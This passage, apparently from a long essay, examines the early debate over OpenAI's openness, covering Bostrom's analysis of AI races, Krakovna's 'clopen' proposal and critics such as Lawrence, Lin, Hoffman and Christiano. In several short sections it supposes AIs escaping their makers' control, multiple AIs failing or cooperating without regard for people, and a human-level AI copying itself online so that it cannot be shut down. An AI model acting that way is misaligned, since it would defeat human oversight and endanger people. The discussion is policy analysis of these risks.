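Sharing code would probably also add teams (raising *n*) and bring their capabilities closer together (lowering µ), and both changes usually increase the danger. But it might reduce enmity (*e*). Armstrong and colleagues suggest "sharing technologies or discoveries" as a way to build trust, and Bostrom similarly says in his paper on openness that developers who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush. When capabilities are public and the number of teams is fixed, the risk depends only on µ divided by *e*, so halving both would leave the danger unchanged. The model therefore supports Bostrom's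 worry only if openness narrows the gaps between developers proportionally more than it reduces their enmity, and nobody has measured either effect.

### What later models change

The model's strangest assumption is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads make a big difference to who wins. In the example they plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when a lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, public knowledge is safer, because rivals who can see that they are far apart compete less.

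They cite the missile race of the 1950s as an example of how ignorance about a rival's progress can speed up a race. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a larger gap between two rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between great powers, partly explains why. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, it won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Under those conditions, Bostrom is right to worry about helping it catch up. But between bitter enemies, being behind may itself make a side dangerous.

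There is also a little evidence of this from people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers played rival companies for an average of ten rounds and could develop their technology safely or unsafely. Players took more risks when they fell behind. A game between volunteers is weak evidence about AI companies, but it suggests that keeping rivals level could have some benefit.

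Bostrom also assumes that when one developer pauses, somebody else will carry on. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, tested that assumption in a model of two firms that can speed up or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if the more advanced AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race when this risk is low, and may either race or pause when it is intermediate. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and equally advanced firms will both pause out of self-interest as long as they haven't gone too far beyond what is safe.

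*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise finds that rival countries have the most reason to pause together when they are nearly level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In that model, a disaster harms every player equally whether or not a given player waits, so it doesn't affect their decisions, and everyone races however terrible the disaster would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader who stops gives safety research time to catch up, which makes everyone safer, including the leader. Their model seems closer to the situation Bostrom describes, in which the leader's six months of work would make a real difference.

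So a close race does not always remove the option to pause, though Bostrom tends to suggest that it does. But Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, which can each see what the other is doing, and they found that pausing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Bostrom feared that openness would produce many competitors, and agreement between two firms is little evidence that twenty could agree. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites another model in which dividing an industry's resources among more developers shifts them toward speed. On balance, the later work leaves Bostrom's argument strongest for openness that brings in many new competitors, and weaker for openness between two leaders who already know their relative positions.

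### Who would have power after the race

In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom quotes Musk's case for openness and partly agrees with it. He argues that in a closer race, a single developer is less likely to become powerful enough to keep the benefits of AI for itself, and more people's preferences are likely to influence the future.

But Bostrom thinks openness also makes a singleton less likely, which could be catastrophic. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can solve major global coordination problems. A democratic world government would count, so one can oppose rule by a small group and still want a singleton.

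Bostrom warns that some future technology may make attack much easier than defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a microorganism that would devastate the natural environment, and protection against it remained prohibitively expensive, somebody in a world with many independent powers would probably release it sooner or later, in a war, as blackmail or by accident. Superintelligent AIs might invent several technologies like this. Bostrom thinks people would find it easier to agree on controls if only a few actors had advanced AI to begin with.

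His other example concerns digital minds, meaning conscious software that can work. Their owners would profit by copying them until another copy earned only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. A country that passed laws to protect them might lose the business to a more permissive one, because software moves easily between countries. An enormous population of minds could end up working as hard as possible in poor conditions, with nobody able to stop it.

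These are good reasons to want coordination, but they don't show that a less open AI race would lead to good coordination. A company or country that won a secretive race might form a singleton and rule badly, with no rival to remove it. Bostrom recognises that a singleton could serve narrow interests, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. His overall judgement that openness seems bad for the political problem, if the aim is to minimise existential risk, depends on that likelihood, so it is much less secure than his argument about pausing.

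### Large teams and lone inventors

Bostrom also asks whether openness would favour people and institutions that are already powerful. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers. Money can buy computers, and governments can control them to some extent, so power after AI arrives would roughly follow wealth and power before it. In a closed race, a single company might instead get ahead through a discovery that nobody else knew about. Someone who trusts existing governments more than AI companies might therefore prefer openness.

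There is an effect in the other direction, which Bostrom illustrates with a small calculation in a note. He warns that it is too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years has a probability *p* of finding it, and a team of *n* researchers has a probability *q*:

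*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. Success requires finding all *k* ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability *p*^*k* and the team with probability *q*^*k*. The team is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed.

With a rate of 0.02 per year, five years of work and a team of ten, *p* is about 9.5% and *q* about 63%. If the AI needs only one idea, the team is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If it needs three, the team is about 293 times as likely to succeed, with roughly a one in four chance of finding all three, compared with less than one in a thousand for the lone researcher.

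The team's advantage comes from combining its members' ideas as well as from having more people. One member can find the first idea, another the second and another the third. If the same ten researchers worked separately and kept their ideas secret, the chance that any of them would find all three would still be below 1%. A closed race therefore strongly favours large organisations, since every developer has to find every idea for itself.

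Openness gives everybody this benefit. If other people have already published two of the three ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises from below 0.1% to 9.5%, and the team's advantage falls from 293 times to 6.6 times. In a race to find the last idea, the team's odds are ten to one, in proportion to its size. An open world contains many more than ten people working alone or in small groups, so it is quite possible that one of them will win.

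Openness could sometimes make it more likely that a small group gains control of the future, which complicates the founders' case. Bostrom thought this could happen if computing power were already plentiful and only a final insight were missing. If computing power were the main obstacle, an individual with that insight still couldn't build the AI, and openness would help the institutions that own the machines. In 2016 he did not know which would be the main obstacle, so he called the effect of openness on existing powers ambiguous.

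### Why many AIs might not check one another

Bostrom considers whether having many AIs, as Altman hoped, could solve the control problem, and he calls the reasoning "quite problematic". The reasoning is that an AI that escaped its makers' control might do less damage if others of similar strength could hold it back.

AIs that restrain one another would not necessarily protect people. Bostrom points out that many modern humans once competed with one another, and this did little for the other human species living alongside them. If several AIs escaped control, they might compete or cooperate without regard for us.

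The AIs might also fail together. If five AIs each had an independent one in ten chance of a serious control flaw, the chance that all five had one would be one in 100,000. If all five shared the code in which such a flaw would occur, the chance would be one in ten. Openness makes it easier to copy code. It may increase the number of AIs while making them more alike, so Bostrom is unsure whether it would produce a more diverse collection.

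Even sound AIs could interact in unexpected ways. Bostrom's example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when simple trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. More intelligent agents that can plan and make agreements with one another might fail in new ways. A balance between them could also end at any time if one AI or a coalition made a decisive technological breakthrough.

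Bostrom tries to construct a version of the founders' argument that works. Perhaps different developers would give their AIs different goals, and those AIs would keep one another in check even if they had the same design. The AIs might then offer people good deals, as companies do when they compete for customers. But companies operate under a state that enforces the law. Without one, he suggests, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, hoping to survive by allying with whichever great power was winning.

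He also notes that if having several AIs really did help, a single developer could build them all and make them equally strong. This doesn't answer Altman's worry about Dr. Evil, because whoever owned all the AIs could direct them together. Bostrom is discussing AIs that nobody controls, while Altman was talking mostly about people misusing AIs they control. Bostrom's objections seriously weaken the claim that more AIs would solve the control problem, but they weaken less the claim that more owners would make it harder for any one person to seize power.

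### Whose interests count

Some of these conclusions depend on how much weight one gives to people who don't exist yet. Bostrom's overall case against openness of code and science is strongest if future generations count as much as we do. Human extinction would then be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Even a small increase in the risk of extinction would matter more than getting the benefits of AI a few years sooner.

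Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has more reason to favour openness, because if it makes AI arrive earlier, more of those people will live to benefit. Someone with this view may also prefer a closer race. Bostrom explains in a note that a future civilisation could be so rich that even a small share of its wealth would give a person nearly everything they could want. Getting some share therefore matters much more than getting a large one, and a close race makes it more likely that many people will get some.

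In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He does this for the sake of analysis and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives the average person a longer life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone is above about 97%.

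Yet when he allows for a delay, the best choice in his models is often a short pause, from a few months to a few years, just after developers become able to build such an AI. People alive today would die in a catastrophe too, so they would gain from anything that made one much less likely and caused only a short delay. This gives them a reason as well to want the leading developer to be able to stop and finish its safety work. They could accept everything Bostrom wrote about pausing and still favour more openness if they thought that earlier and more widely shared benefits were worth the extra risk.

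## Which kinds of openness did the critics favour, and could a lab open first and close later?

Alexander ended his post hoping that OpenAI would have some way of deciding which results to hold back. In the months that followed, Nick Bostrom and Victoria Krakovna tried to work out what a laboratory should share, and both wanted it to share a good deal.

### What Bostrom would share

In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom treats openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions". A laboratory might publish all of its safety methods, an outline of its goals and none of its code. He judges each kind of openness separately when a laboratory can reveal one without revealing much about the others.

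| What a laboratory might share | Bostrom's verdict | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, risky late in the race | Useful techniques spread faster, but a closer race makes it harder for a careful leader to slow down. |
| Data | Much like science and code | Sharing may expose users' private information. Many data sets suit one application and do little for research. |
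| Safety techniques and risk analysis | "Unambiguously good", if little else leaks out | Everyone can use better methods of control, and outsiders can improve them. |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals who know where they stand may race harder. |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome | Projects with widely shared goals gain support, and trust reduces the pressure to cut corners on safety. |

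Bostrom's worry about losing the option to pause applies mainly to openness about science and code. Someone could agree with him and still ask OpenAI to publish much more about its plans, board and safety work.

His condition on safety techniques can be hard to meet. For example, training a language model on people's ratings of its answers can make it better behaved and also more useful to customers, so a laboratory that explains the method helps its rivals with both.

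Bostrom is least sure about openness on capabilities. If outsiders know what AI can do and what developers expect next, they can plan for it and work more on the control problem if the danger looks serious. A government could also see when it would need to take over a leading project. Publishing code would make a takeover less likely, because the work would spread across many countries and leave less for any government to seize. Bostrom doesn't say whether a takeover would be good, since that depends partly on who would otherwise control the AI.

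Bostrom also considers whom to tell. He imagines technocrats who would inform only selected experts, and who would point to Europe's arguments over genetically modified crops, where public involvement may have delayed a useful technology. Supporters of direct democracy would reply that programmers, executives and officials have their own interests and shouldn't settle the matter among themselves. Bostrom leaves the dispute open, but thinks that on balance it would probably be good for many people to have more foresight.

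On goals and governance, he wants laboratories to do more than publish. They could own shares in one another, run joint research projects or pledge to collaborate, perhaps with a neutral third party monitoring their progress. A company that owns part of a rival benefits if the rival succeeds first, so it has less reason to take risks to beat it.

### Why sharing looked good in the near term

Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness would be desirable if only the near-term effects mattered. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't leave less for others, so giving it away lets more people benefit at very little cost. He expected the immediate effect to be small because developers had already published so much.

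He also thought faster progress would do more good than harm for some time. For example, about 1.2 million people were dying on the roads each year, and self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths. He took surveillance, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and lost jobs seriously, but expected economic growth and other benefits to outweigh them. A laboratory could make exceptions, such as keeping the code for autonomous weapons secret, but not for most basic research, because the same learning algorithm might help both a hospital and an army.

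A less obvious question is who would pay for research that anyone could copy. Bostrom agreed that companies would have weaker reasons to invest if a rule forced them to share, but he thought several reasons would survive:

- A company that does its own research keeps the skills it needs to understand and use other people's.
- Copying an idea takes time, so whoever had it first still gets a head start.
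- The inventor may own something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company that finds a way to reach its own buried ore profits even if its competitors copy the technique, and a software company can give away a program and charge for support.

The last of these is now a common reason for companies to release AI. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes how openness brought customers to Google's specialised AI servers. A company can also benefit if its free software becomes an industry standard, because its later inventions then fit more easily into everyone's products.

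Sharing also saves inventors from negotiating over many overlapping patents. Bostrom could not tell whether a general rule in favour of openness would speed research up or slow it down. He noted that people might still gain if it slowed research slightly, because they would get existing technology sooner and more cheaply.

He particularly stressed recruitment. Researchers publish partly to prove their skill to colleagues and future employers, and the most talented young researchers have the most to gain from doing so, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to let them publish. This fits Musk's private remark that the point of OpenAI's announcement was to attract talent. But a laboratory can let its staff publish and still patent their inventions, so OpenAI's promise to share its patents went further than recruitment required.

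These incentives are real, but they last only as long as openness benefits the company. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes the choice between open and closed as often strategic, shaped by business models, regulation and a company's long-term position. A company that publishes to win customers or staff may stop once it has enough of them.

### Would outsiders make AI safer?

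Openness might also bring in outside experts who could find dangers that the developers had missed. But Bostrom points out that secrecy keeps out people who would make an AI more capable as well as people who would make it safer. If openness helps both groups equally, both kinds of work go faster. Safety improves relative to capability only if outsiders contribute more to safety than to capability.

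Bostrom thinks outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capability, because developers can fool themselves more easily about safety. A team will find out in the first game if its program can't play chess, but it may not discover a hidden flaw until there is an accident. If developers tend to be optimistic, outsiders will find more mistakes to correct in the developers' safety work. Bostrom compares this to the debate over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists questioned the wisdom of flu researchers' work.

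Outsiders may also care more about safety. A safer AI benefits everybody, whoever pays for the work, so people with no stake in a company's product may be more willing to work on safety. But Bostrom concedes that volunteers also like to enjoy themselves and show off their skills, and that making an AI more capable may suit them better. An exceptionally careful laboratory could find that less careful outsiders weakened its focus on safety. He adds that most laboratories will consider themselves exceptionally careful, so they could easily use this argument as an excuse for secrecy.

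Bostrom first says "one might speculate" that safety gains more from outsiders, but in his conclusions he calls the benefit important. The first description seems to fit his evidence better, since he offers plausible reasons and an analogy. He is more cautious about whether open collaboration would change the design of the AI itself. Many contributors adding pieces, as a coral reef grows, might produce a more modular system, but he can't tell whether that would make it easier to control.

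Outsiders can sometimes help without a public release. Bostrom wants laboratories to involve external researchers when this wouldn't disclose too much sensitive information. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes a similar case for secure collaborations, and treats open-sourcing as one of several ways to let more people help develop and evaluate AI.

### Opening early and closing late

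Bostrom's objection to sharing science and code applies to the final stage of the race to build advanced AI. If that stage is still far off, rivals will probably have learned today's discoveries by then, whether or not anyone publishes them now. A project might therefore start open, gain the near-term benefits and close before the dangerous period begins.

A formula from Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, helps to show when this works. Suppose that a laboratory withholds a model, and that a rival has a constant chance of getting an equivalent elsewhere, by building it, stealing it or using somebody else's. If this happens at a rate of λ per year, the probability that the rival still has no equivalent after *t* years is:

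e^(−λ*t*)

This is also how much an immediate release would raise the rival's chance of having the capability at that time. For sophisticated adversaries, Commey uses a rate of 0.95, which means an average wait of just over a year. At that rate, the release would raise the adversary's chance by 39 percentage points after one year, but by less than one point after five. At a rate of 0.1, it would still raise the chance by 61 points after five years.

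Commey assumed the rate of 0.95 instead of measuring it, and the formula applies to finished models. Research may have longer-lasting effects, because a rival that learns something early can use it to make further discoveries. Still, the numbers support Bostrom's point that a lab loses little by being open early if others would soon have made the same discovery and the final stage is many years away.

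The plan also requires a laboratory to notice when the final stage has begun. In Alexander's hard takeoff, it might have only a month, and it might already have published the crucial idea. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues that sharing has been beneficial so far, but that the risks may outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models. This version of the timing argument doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff. The paper also warns that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory had closed because its work was dangerous or because it was valuable.

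Bostrom also argued that if "a policy of openness is reversible," it cannot be a credible commitment to share the benefits of AI. A main reason for wanting openness was to stop anyone monopolising those benefits, but a laboratory that can become secretive when AI gets powerful can also keep them for itself.

Credibility matters because the prospect of a share will slow rivals down only if they trust the winner not to change its mind, and the winner will be most tempted to change it once it has something enormously valuable. Years of publishing papers on image recognition give rivals little assurance that a lab would still share then.

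Early openness might become harder to reverse if researchers came to expect it, or if a laboratory made promises it couldn't easily withdraw. Bostrom thought this would encourage cooperation but also keep the race close. The easier it is for a laboratory to stop sharing its code, the less its rivals can rely on that sharing.

One way around this is to make a binding promise about something other than code. For example, a laboratory could give its rivals shares in its future profits and still keep its methods secret. Sutskever proposed part of this in the private email quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that OpenAI need not share the science. He didn't include any way to make that promise binding.

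### The cost of starting open

Bostrom adds in a note that if a closed laboratory can open more easily than an open one can close, a laboratory that starts open gives up a valuable option.

Suppose some research has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that sharing it would do 10 units of good if it is harmless and 100 units of harm if it is dangerous. Sharing it immediately is worth 4.5 units on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100). Now suppose the laboratory could wait a year, find out whether the research was dangerous and publish only if it wasn't. Even if the delay reduced the benefit by a fifth, waiting would be worth 7.6 units on average (0.95 × 8). Waiting has no advantage if the laboratory learns nothing during the year.

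In the bachelor's thesis *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, which builds on Bostrom's and Krakovna's categories, Reddel (2020) gives three reasons why closing is harder. Scientists and programmers have a long tradition of sharing. A laboratory that becomes more secretive risks a backlash, as OpenAI discovered in 2019 when it delayed releasing its full GPT-2 language model. And once other people have downloaded a paper or program, deleting the original doesn't remove their copies.

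Reddel models the resulting bias towards openness as a series of draws from an urn of coloured balls. Red stands for openness, and the rules add far more red balls than blue ones, so eventually almost every draw is red. Laboratories might similarly drift towards complete openness and get stuck there. Reddel admits that the bias may be tiny or may affect only some kinds of information, and that advanced AI might arrive long before laboratories reached that point.

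The third reason is the strongest. A laboratory can survive a backlash, as OpenAI's later closure showed, but it can't make its competitors forget what they have read. But staying closed also had a drawback that Bostrom doesn't mention in his note. In 2015 OpenAI was trying to hire researchers away from much richer companies, and it might have struggled if it had barred them from publishing. A new laboratory would have found it difficult to follow Reddel's recommendation of minimal openness about science, code, data and development tools.

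Bostrom's advice about the final stage also assumes that developers are still racing. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recommends almost the opposite if the United States and China have made a verifiable safety agreement. The public would immediately see nearly all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs. If the agreement kept both countries from rushing ahead, a careful developer would no longer need a secret lead to pause. The two recommendations are compatible because Bostrom was considering more openness without such an agreement.

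Bostrom did not change his position between 2016 and 2017. The 2016 technical report version of *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* already contained the journal article's verdicts, its argument about closing later and its note about starting open. The journal article still calls OpenAI "recently announced", although the laboratory was well over a year old when it appeared. The main addition is a box of policy implications, in which Bostrom describes partial openness as apparently desirable if it lets outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals. The box makes his support for some kinds of openness easier to notice, but that support follows from what he had written in 2016.

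### Krakovna's "Clopen AI"

In a post in August 2016, Krakovna argued that complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed really bad. She understood why people feared letting one company build human-level AI and choose its values, and why they feared giving it to everyone. For the post, she borrowed the word "clopen" from mathematics, where it describes a set that is both open and closed.

She divided information about AI into strategic information, which includes a laboratory's goals, forecasts and ethics board membership, and technical information, which includes papers, data and source code. She took Bostrom to favour openness about strategic information in both the short and long term. This simplifies his view a little, because he had mixed feelings about publishing forecasts.

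Krakovna added a distinction between kinds of technical information. She thought papers and data were more important to research than code, and less dangerous. Other researchers often struggled to reproduce a neural network's results from a paper, because they had to find the right settings and might be using different hardware. But anyone with enough computing power could run the complete code for a human-level AI, and might then be unable to shut it down or stop it copying itself across the internet.

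But she didn't want laboratories to withhold all their code. Researchers wanted recognition and needed to check one another's results, so a total ban was impractical. She suggested publishing the objective function, which defines the AI's goal, but not the optimiser, which works out how to achieve it. A delivery company might, for example, reveal that its program minimises fuel use and late parcels but keep its route-finding method secret. The public could then check whether an AI's goals reflected society's values without being able to build the AI.

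Finally, Krakovna wanted the leading companies to write joint guidelines on what to share. She admitted that compliance would be hard to verify, but saw little harm in writing them down. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) later found that competing AI companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, lose little when another company breaks an agreement and gain little by breaking it themselves. Guidelines on sharing safety methods should meet these conditions fairly well. A rule against publishing impressive results would be harder to maintain, since a company that broke it could attract the best researchers.

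### Do her divisions work for trained models?

Krakovna's list of technical information doesn't include a model's weights, which largely determine its behaviour. Her distinction between papers and code is therefore less useful today. Someone with the training code for a large language model must still train it, while someone with the weights needs only enough hardware to run it. Her warning about releasing all the code for a human-level AI still makes sense, but it now applies mainly to the weights.

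Releasing weights also makes early openness harder to reverse. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) says that developers of open models can't withdraw access or monitor how people use them. A laboratory that closes can keep its next model private, but the old one remains in circulation. That may matter little once better models are available, unless the old one could already do serious harm.

Both critics probably underestimated the importance of data. Bostrom expected many data sets to serve a single application, but a large collection of text can help train a model for thousands of tasks. Publishing the collection would show outsiders what a model was trained on and also give competitors something valuable.

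Publishing the objective function raises the most problems. When developers first train a language model, its objective is usually to predict the next word in a text. The public would learn almost nothing from that objective about whether the finished model was honest or would help somebody build a weapon. Developers often then train the model with a second neural network that scores its answers. That network is closer to what Krakovna had in mind, but it also consists of weights, so people can't simply read it to find out what it rewards. Even if they could, the model might have learned something different from what the scores were meant to teach.

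Her aim of letting people check an AI without giving them the means to build it is still a good one. Outsiders can get closer to that aim by testing a trained model's behaviour on the company's own servers. As Commey notes, the company can monitor this use and withdraw access, but it may also see what the testers are doing or exclude them. If outsiders could download the weights, they could examine the model in private and modify it, but they could also remove its safeguards.

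## What else did outside observers object to?

Bostrom and Krakovna worried that OpenAI might give away too much, but Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, feared that most people would have little use for what it planned to share. Other observers had doubts about OpenAI itself, asking why its founders should decide what was good for humanity and whether another AI laboratory would do more harm than good.

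### Algorithms without data

Lawrence was general chair of the Montreal conference that coincided with OpenAI's launch. Three days after the announcement, he wrote an opinion piece in The Guardian, *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015), that called the plan to publish code and papers admirable but only a first step. In machine learning, programmers write a method that the computer uses to learn from data, instead of writing out the rules for its decisions. Lawrence compared the algorithm to a recipe, the data to eggs and flour, and a company's data centers to the baking facilities.

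If two companies used the same published code to recommend films, for example, the one with ten million customers' viewing histories would make much better recommendations than the one with a hundred. Lawrence thought this was probably why Google and Facebook had shared their methods so freely. University researchers had come up with the ideas behind the recent advances in AI, but a lack of data and computing power had held them back. The big companies had plenty of both. The algorithms that made them money predicted people's interests to choose adverts, and they relied on enormous records of what people did online, which a competitor could not get by copying the algorithm.

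Lawrence therefore asked where OpenAI would get enough data for its own research. He also argued that AI could not benefit everyone until everyone had a source of good data, which he likened to a local farmers' market. He expected providing such a source to be much harder than sharing code. He had an interest in the subject, having founded the Open Data Science Initiative in 2014.

In January 2016, Reddit users raised the same problem in a public question session with OpenAI's researchers, which Futurism published in edited form. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, replied that OpenAI would build a data set if it found one that would advance research, but he thought researchers could often do very good work with existing data. He said data was a more immediate problem for a company that needed a strong result than for a researcher trying to invent a better model. Another user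 asked how OpenAI could keep its research open if companies lent it data that it couldn't publish. Zaremba said it would mostly use public data sets. If it came to rely on private data, it would try to persuade the owner to release an anonymised version, or use the private data as little as possible.

This was a fair answer about OpenAI's own research, but it largely supported Lawrence's point about everyone else. A small company or a hospital that wants a working system is in the position of Zaremba's company, and needs data as well as a clever method. Zaremba's colleague Andrej Karpathy gave data more weight. He said that with a graphics chip from the year 2100, his existing networks would train much faster, but he would still be short of suitable data and wouldn't know what software to run.

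Lawrence seems to have overestimated the importance of private records. OpenAI's later language models were trained largely on text from the public internet, which a laboratory could collect without owning a search engine or a social network. But he was right that data would be harder to open than code. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research* describes the data and processes used to train ChatGPT as closely held by OpenAI and its funder Microsoft. Lawrence also didn't consider open weights, which in his comparison amount to giving away the finished cake. People who download a model can use it without having the training data, though they can't tell what that data was.

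His argument also weakens the case against openness. If published code is of little use without data and computing power, sharing it won't do much for a lone Dr. Amoral, nor will it give everyone the similarly powerful AI that Altman hoped for. It will most help people who already have the data and computing power.

### Who decides what benefits humanity?

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly who studies the ethics of automation, raised a different problem in MIT Technology Review (2015) four days after the launch. OpenAI said it was aiming at a good outcome for all, and Lin asked who would get to define it. He noted that some of the backers had well-known libertarian views, which the public might not share. He also thought it ethically questionable that Tesla, Musk's car company, had tested unfinished self-driving technology on public roads, where other people had not agreed to take part.

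In the launch post, the founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", which suggests a reply. If everybody has an AI and uses it for their own purposes, nobody has to choose a good outcome on behalf of humanity.

But that already answers Lin's question, and in a rather libertarian way. People's wills conflict. An employer may want an AI that monitors the staff all day, and the staff may not, so somebody still has to decide who gets their way. Somebody at OpenAI also had to decide what to build and release. Futurism reported that when a Reddit user asked about an ethics committee, Ilya Sutskever said OpenAI was starting with one made up of Musk and Altman and would expand it over time. That committee offered little independent oversight, since both men co-chaired OpenAI.

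Lin added that removing the profit motive doesn't stop things from going wrong. Robohub's *Artificial Intelligence and Nonprofits* (2015), republished from the Digital Civil Society Lab, similarly argued that there was no reason to assume non-profit status was enough. It called for institutions that could create and hold digital resources for the public over the long term, and questioned whether the existing form of non-profit corporation was suitable.

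OpenAI's legal form did matter, since a non-profit has no shareholders demanding a return and must pursue its stated purpose. However, "benefiting humanity" is so broad that a board could use it to defend publishing everything or nothing. Lin's objection therefore applies to a secretive laboratory as well as an open one, as does Hibbard's later question about how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good.

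### Were the founders helping themselves?

Ben Thompson (2015), who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought OpenAI was easiest to understand "through the lens of business". He was interested in data, as Lawrence was, and also in recruitment. Lawrence had noticed that OpenAI, Google and Facebook all held parties with open bars at the Montreal conference to attract talented researchers. Sutskever later confirmed part of Thompson's interpretation in the private email that Willison quotes, where he called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes".

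The blogger who asked that December whether everyone should be able to build a bomb was more suspicious. He guessed that Musk and Altman had no large stake in Google or Facebook and wanted one in whatever came next. He also found it comforting that most AI talent worked at universities and a few big companies, because he thought Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg were already rich and had no incentive to destroy the world. This is a weak reason for comfort if the main danger is an accident, which doesn't require a motive.

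A commenter in an online discussion of the launch had a kinder explanation for why OpenAI talked so much about openness. The commenter said that a billion-dollar AI project with such famous backers would otherwise look like a grab for power, and that the talk might also persuade other people to cooperate.

Selfish motives would not make the openness premise false. The founders could have wanted both talent and a safer world, since a laboratory needs good researchers to do much good. The motives matter more for predicting how long the openness would last. Another commenter pointed out at the time that nothing would force OpenAI to keep publishing if it later decided that publishing was unwise. The commenter meant this as reassurance, but it is less reassuring if OpenAI published mainly to attract staff.

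### A competitor for DeepMind

Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) objected to the laboratory's existence as well as its openness. Hoffman, a blogger worried about superintelligence, argued that if OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence, the laboratory was encouraging a dangerous race, and if not, it was drawing money and attention away from the control problem.

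On the first possibility, Hoffman's argument is much like Alexander's and Bostrom's, and he refers readers to both. DeepMind had been comfortably ahead, but OpenAI was now a credible rival, and its published results could help create others. He thought this made DeepMind more dangerous too, however safe it had been before.

He also describes how mistrust can make two teams rush even when both care about safety, because each trusts its own precautions more than the other's. If one team sees the other hurrying, it may launch an AI that is probably safe in order to forestall one that it thinks probably isn't.

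Several readers replied in the comments that OpenAI and DeepMind were not the only competitors. Google Brain and the AI groups at Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all existed before OpenAI. Hoffman conceded that he might have been misled about DeepMind's importance. The number of existing competitors makes a big difference to his argument. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, if no team knows any team's capability and both enmity and µ are 1, adding a second team to a field of one raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Adding a sixth team to a field of five raises it only from 80% to 83%.

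A commenter, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that a race was starting but thought OpenAI had little to do with it. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one and then won 60 games against other professionals. Schreiber expected governments in East Asia, where Go has been important for centuries, to respond by investing much more. If he was right, an impressive demonstration can start a race even when the developer doesn't publish its code. He also thought OpenAI could help by publishing good safety tests, because it would then matter less who finished first.

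### Paul Christiano's defence

The most careful reply to Hoffman came from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI and Hoffman's former housemate, who said he was speaking only for himself. He agreed that coordination is generally harder with more groups, but thought Hoffman had exaggerated the effect and that a new group with good intentions might even make cooperation easier. He asked what Hoffman would have done in Musk's position if he had believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively. Few people, Christiano argued, would do nothing and hope for the best. He therefore thought the real disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well.

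This is a good reply to the claim that a new competitor must make things worse. But every founder of a new laboratory can give the same reply, including one whose confidence is misplaced. If several groups each start a laboratory because they distrust the existing ones, together they will produce the crowded race they all wanted to avoid.

Christiano also accepted that openness would bring more people into AI and make coordination harder. He thought the harm was small because a monopoly on AI had never been likely, and because later competitors would depend much more on hardware and researchers than on access to research results from 2017. Meanwhile, he thought openness would improve the lives of people already living. He admitted that an unconditional promise to publish everything could become a problem, and wished OpenAI had explained itself differently.

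He was probably right about hardware, but he may have underestimated that year's research. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design that OpenAI later used for its GPT language models. Publishing did help to create a strong competitor, as Hoffman feared, though it was Google's publishing that helped OpenAI.

Hoffman was not reassured when people close to OpenAI said it would not publish anything dangerous. He called the conflicting statements "strategic ambiguity", and thought experts should object publicly when an organisation promised to do something harmful, whatever it said in private. He also reported that many people in the field had tried to make a case for OpenAI, but he had found nobody willing to defend the original plan as their own opinion.

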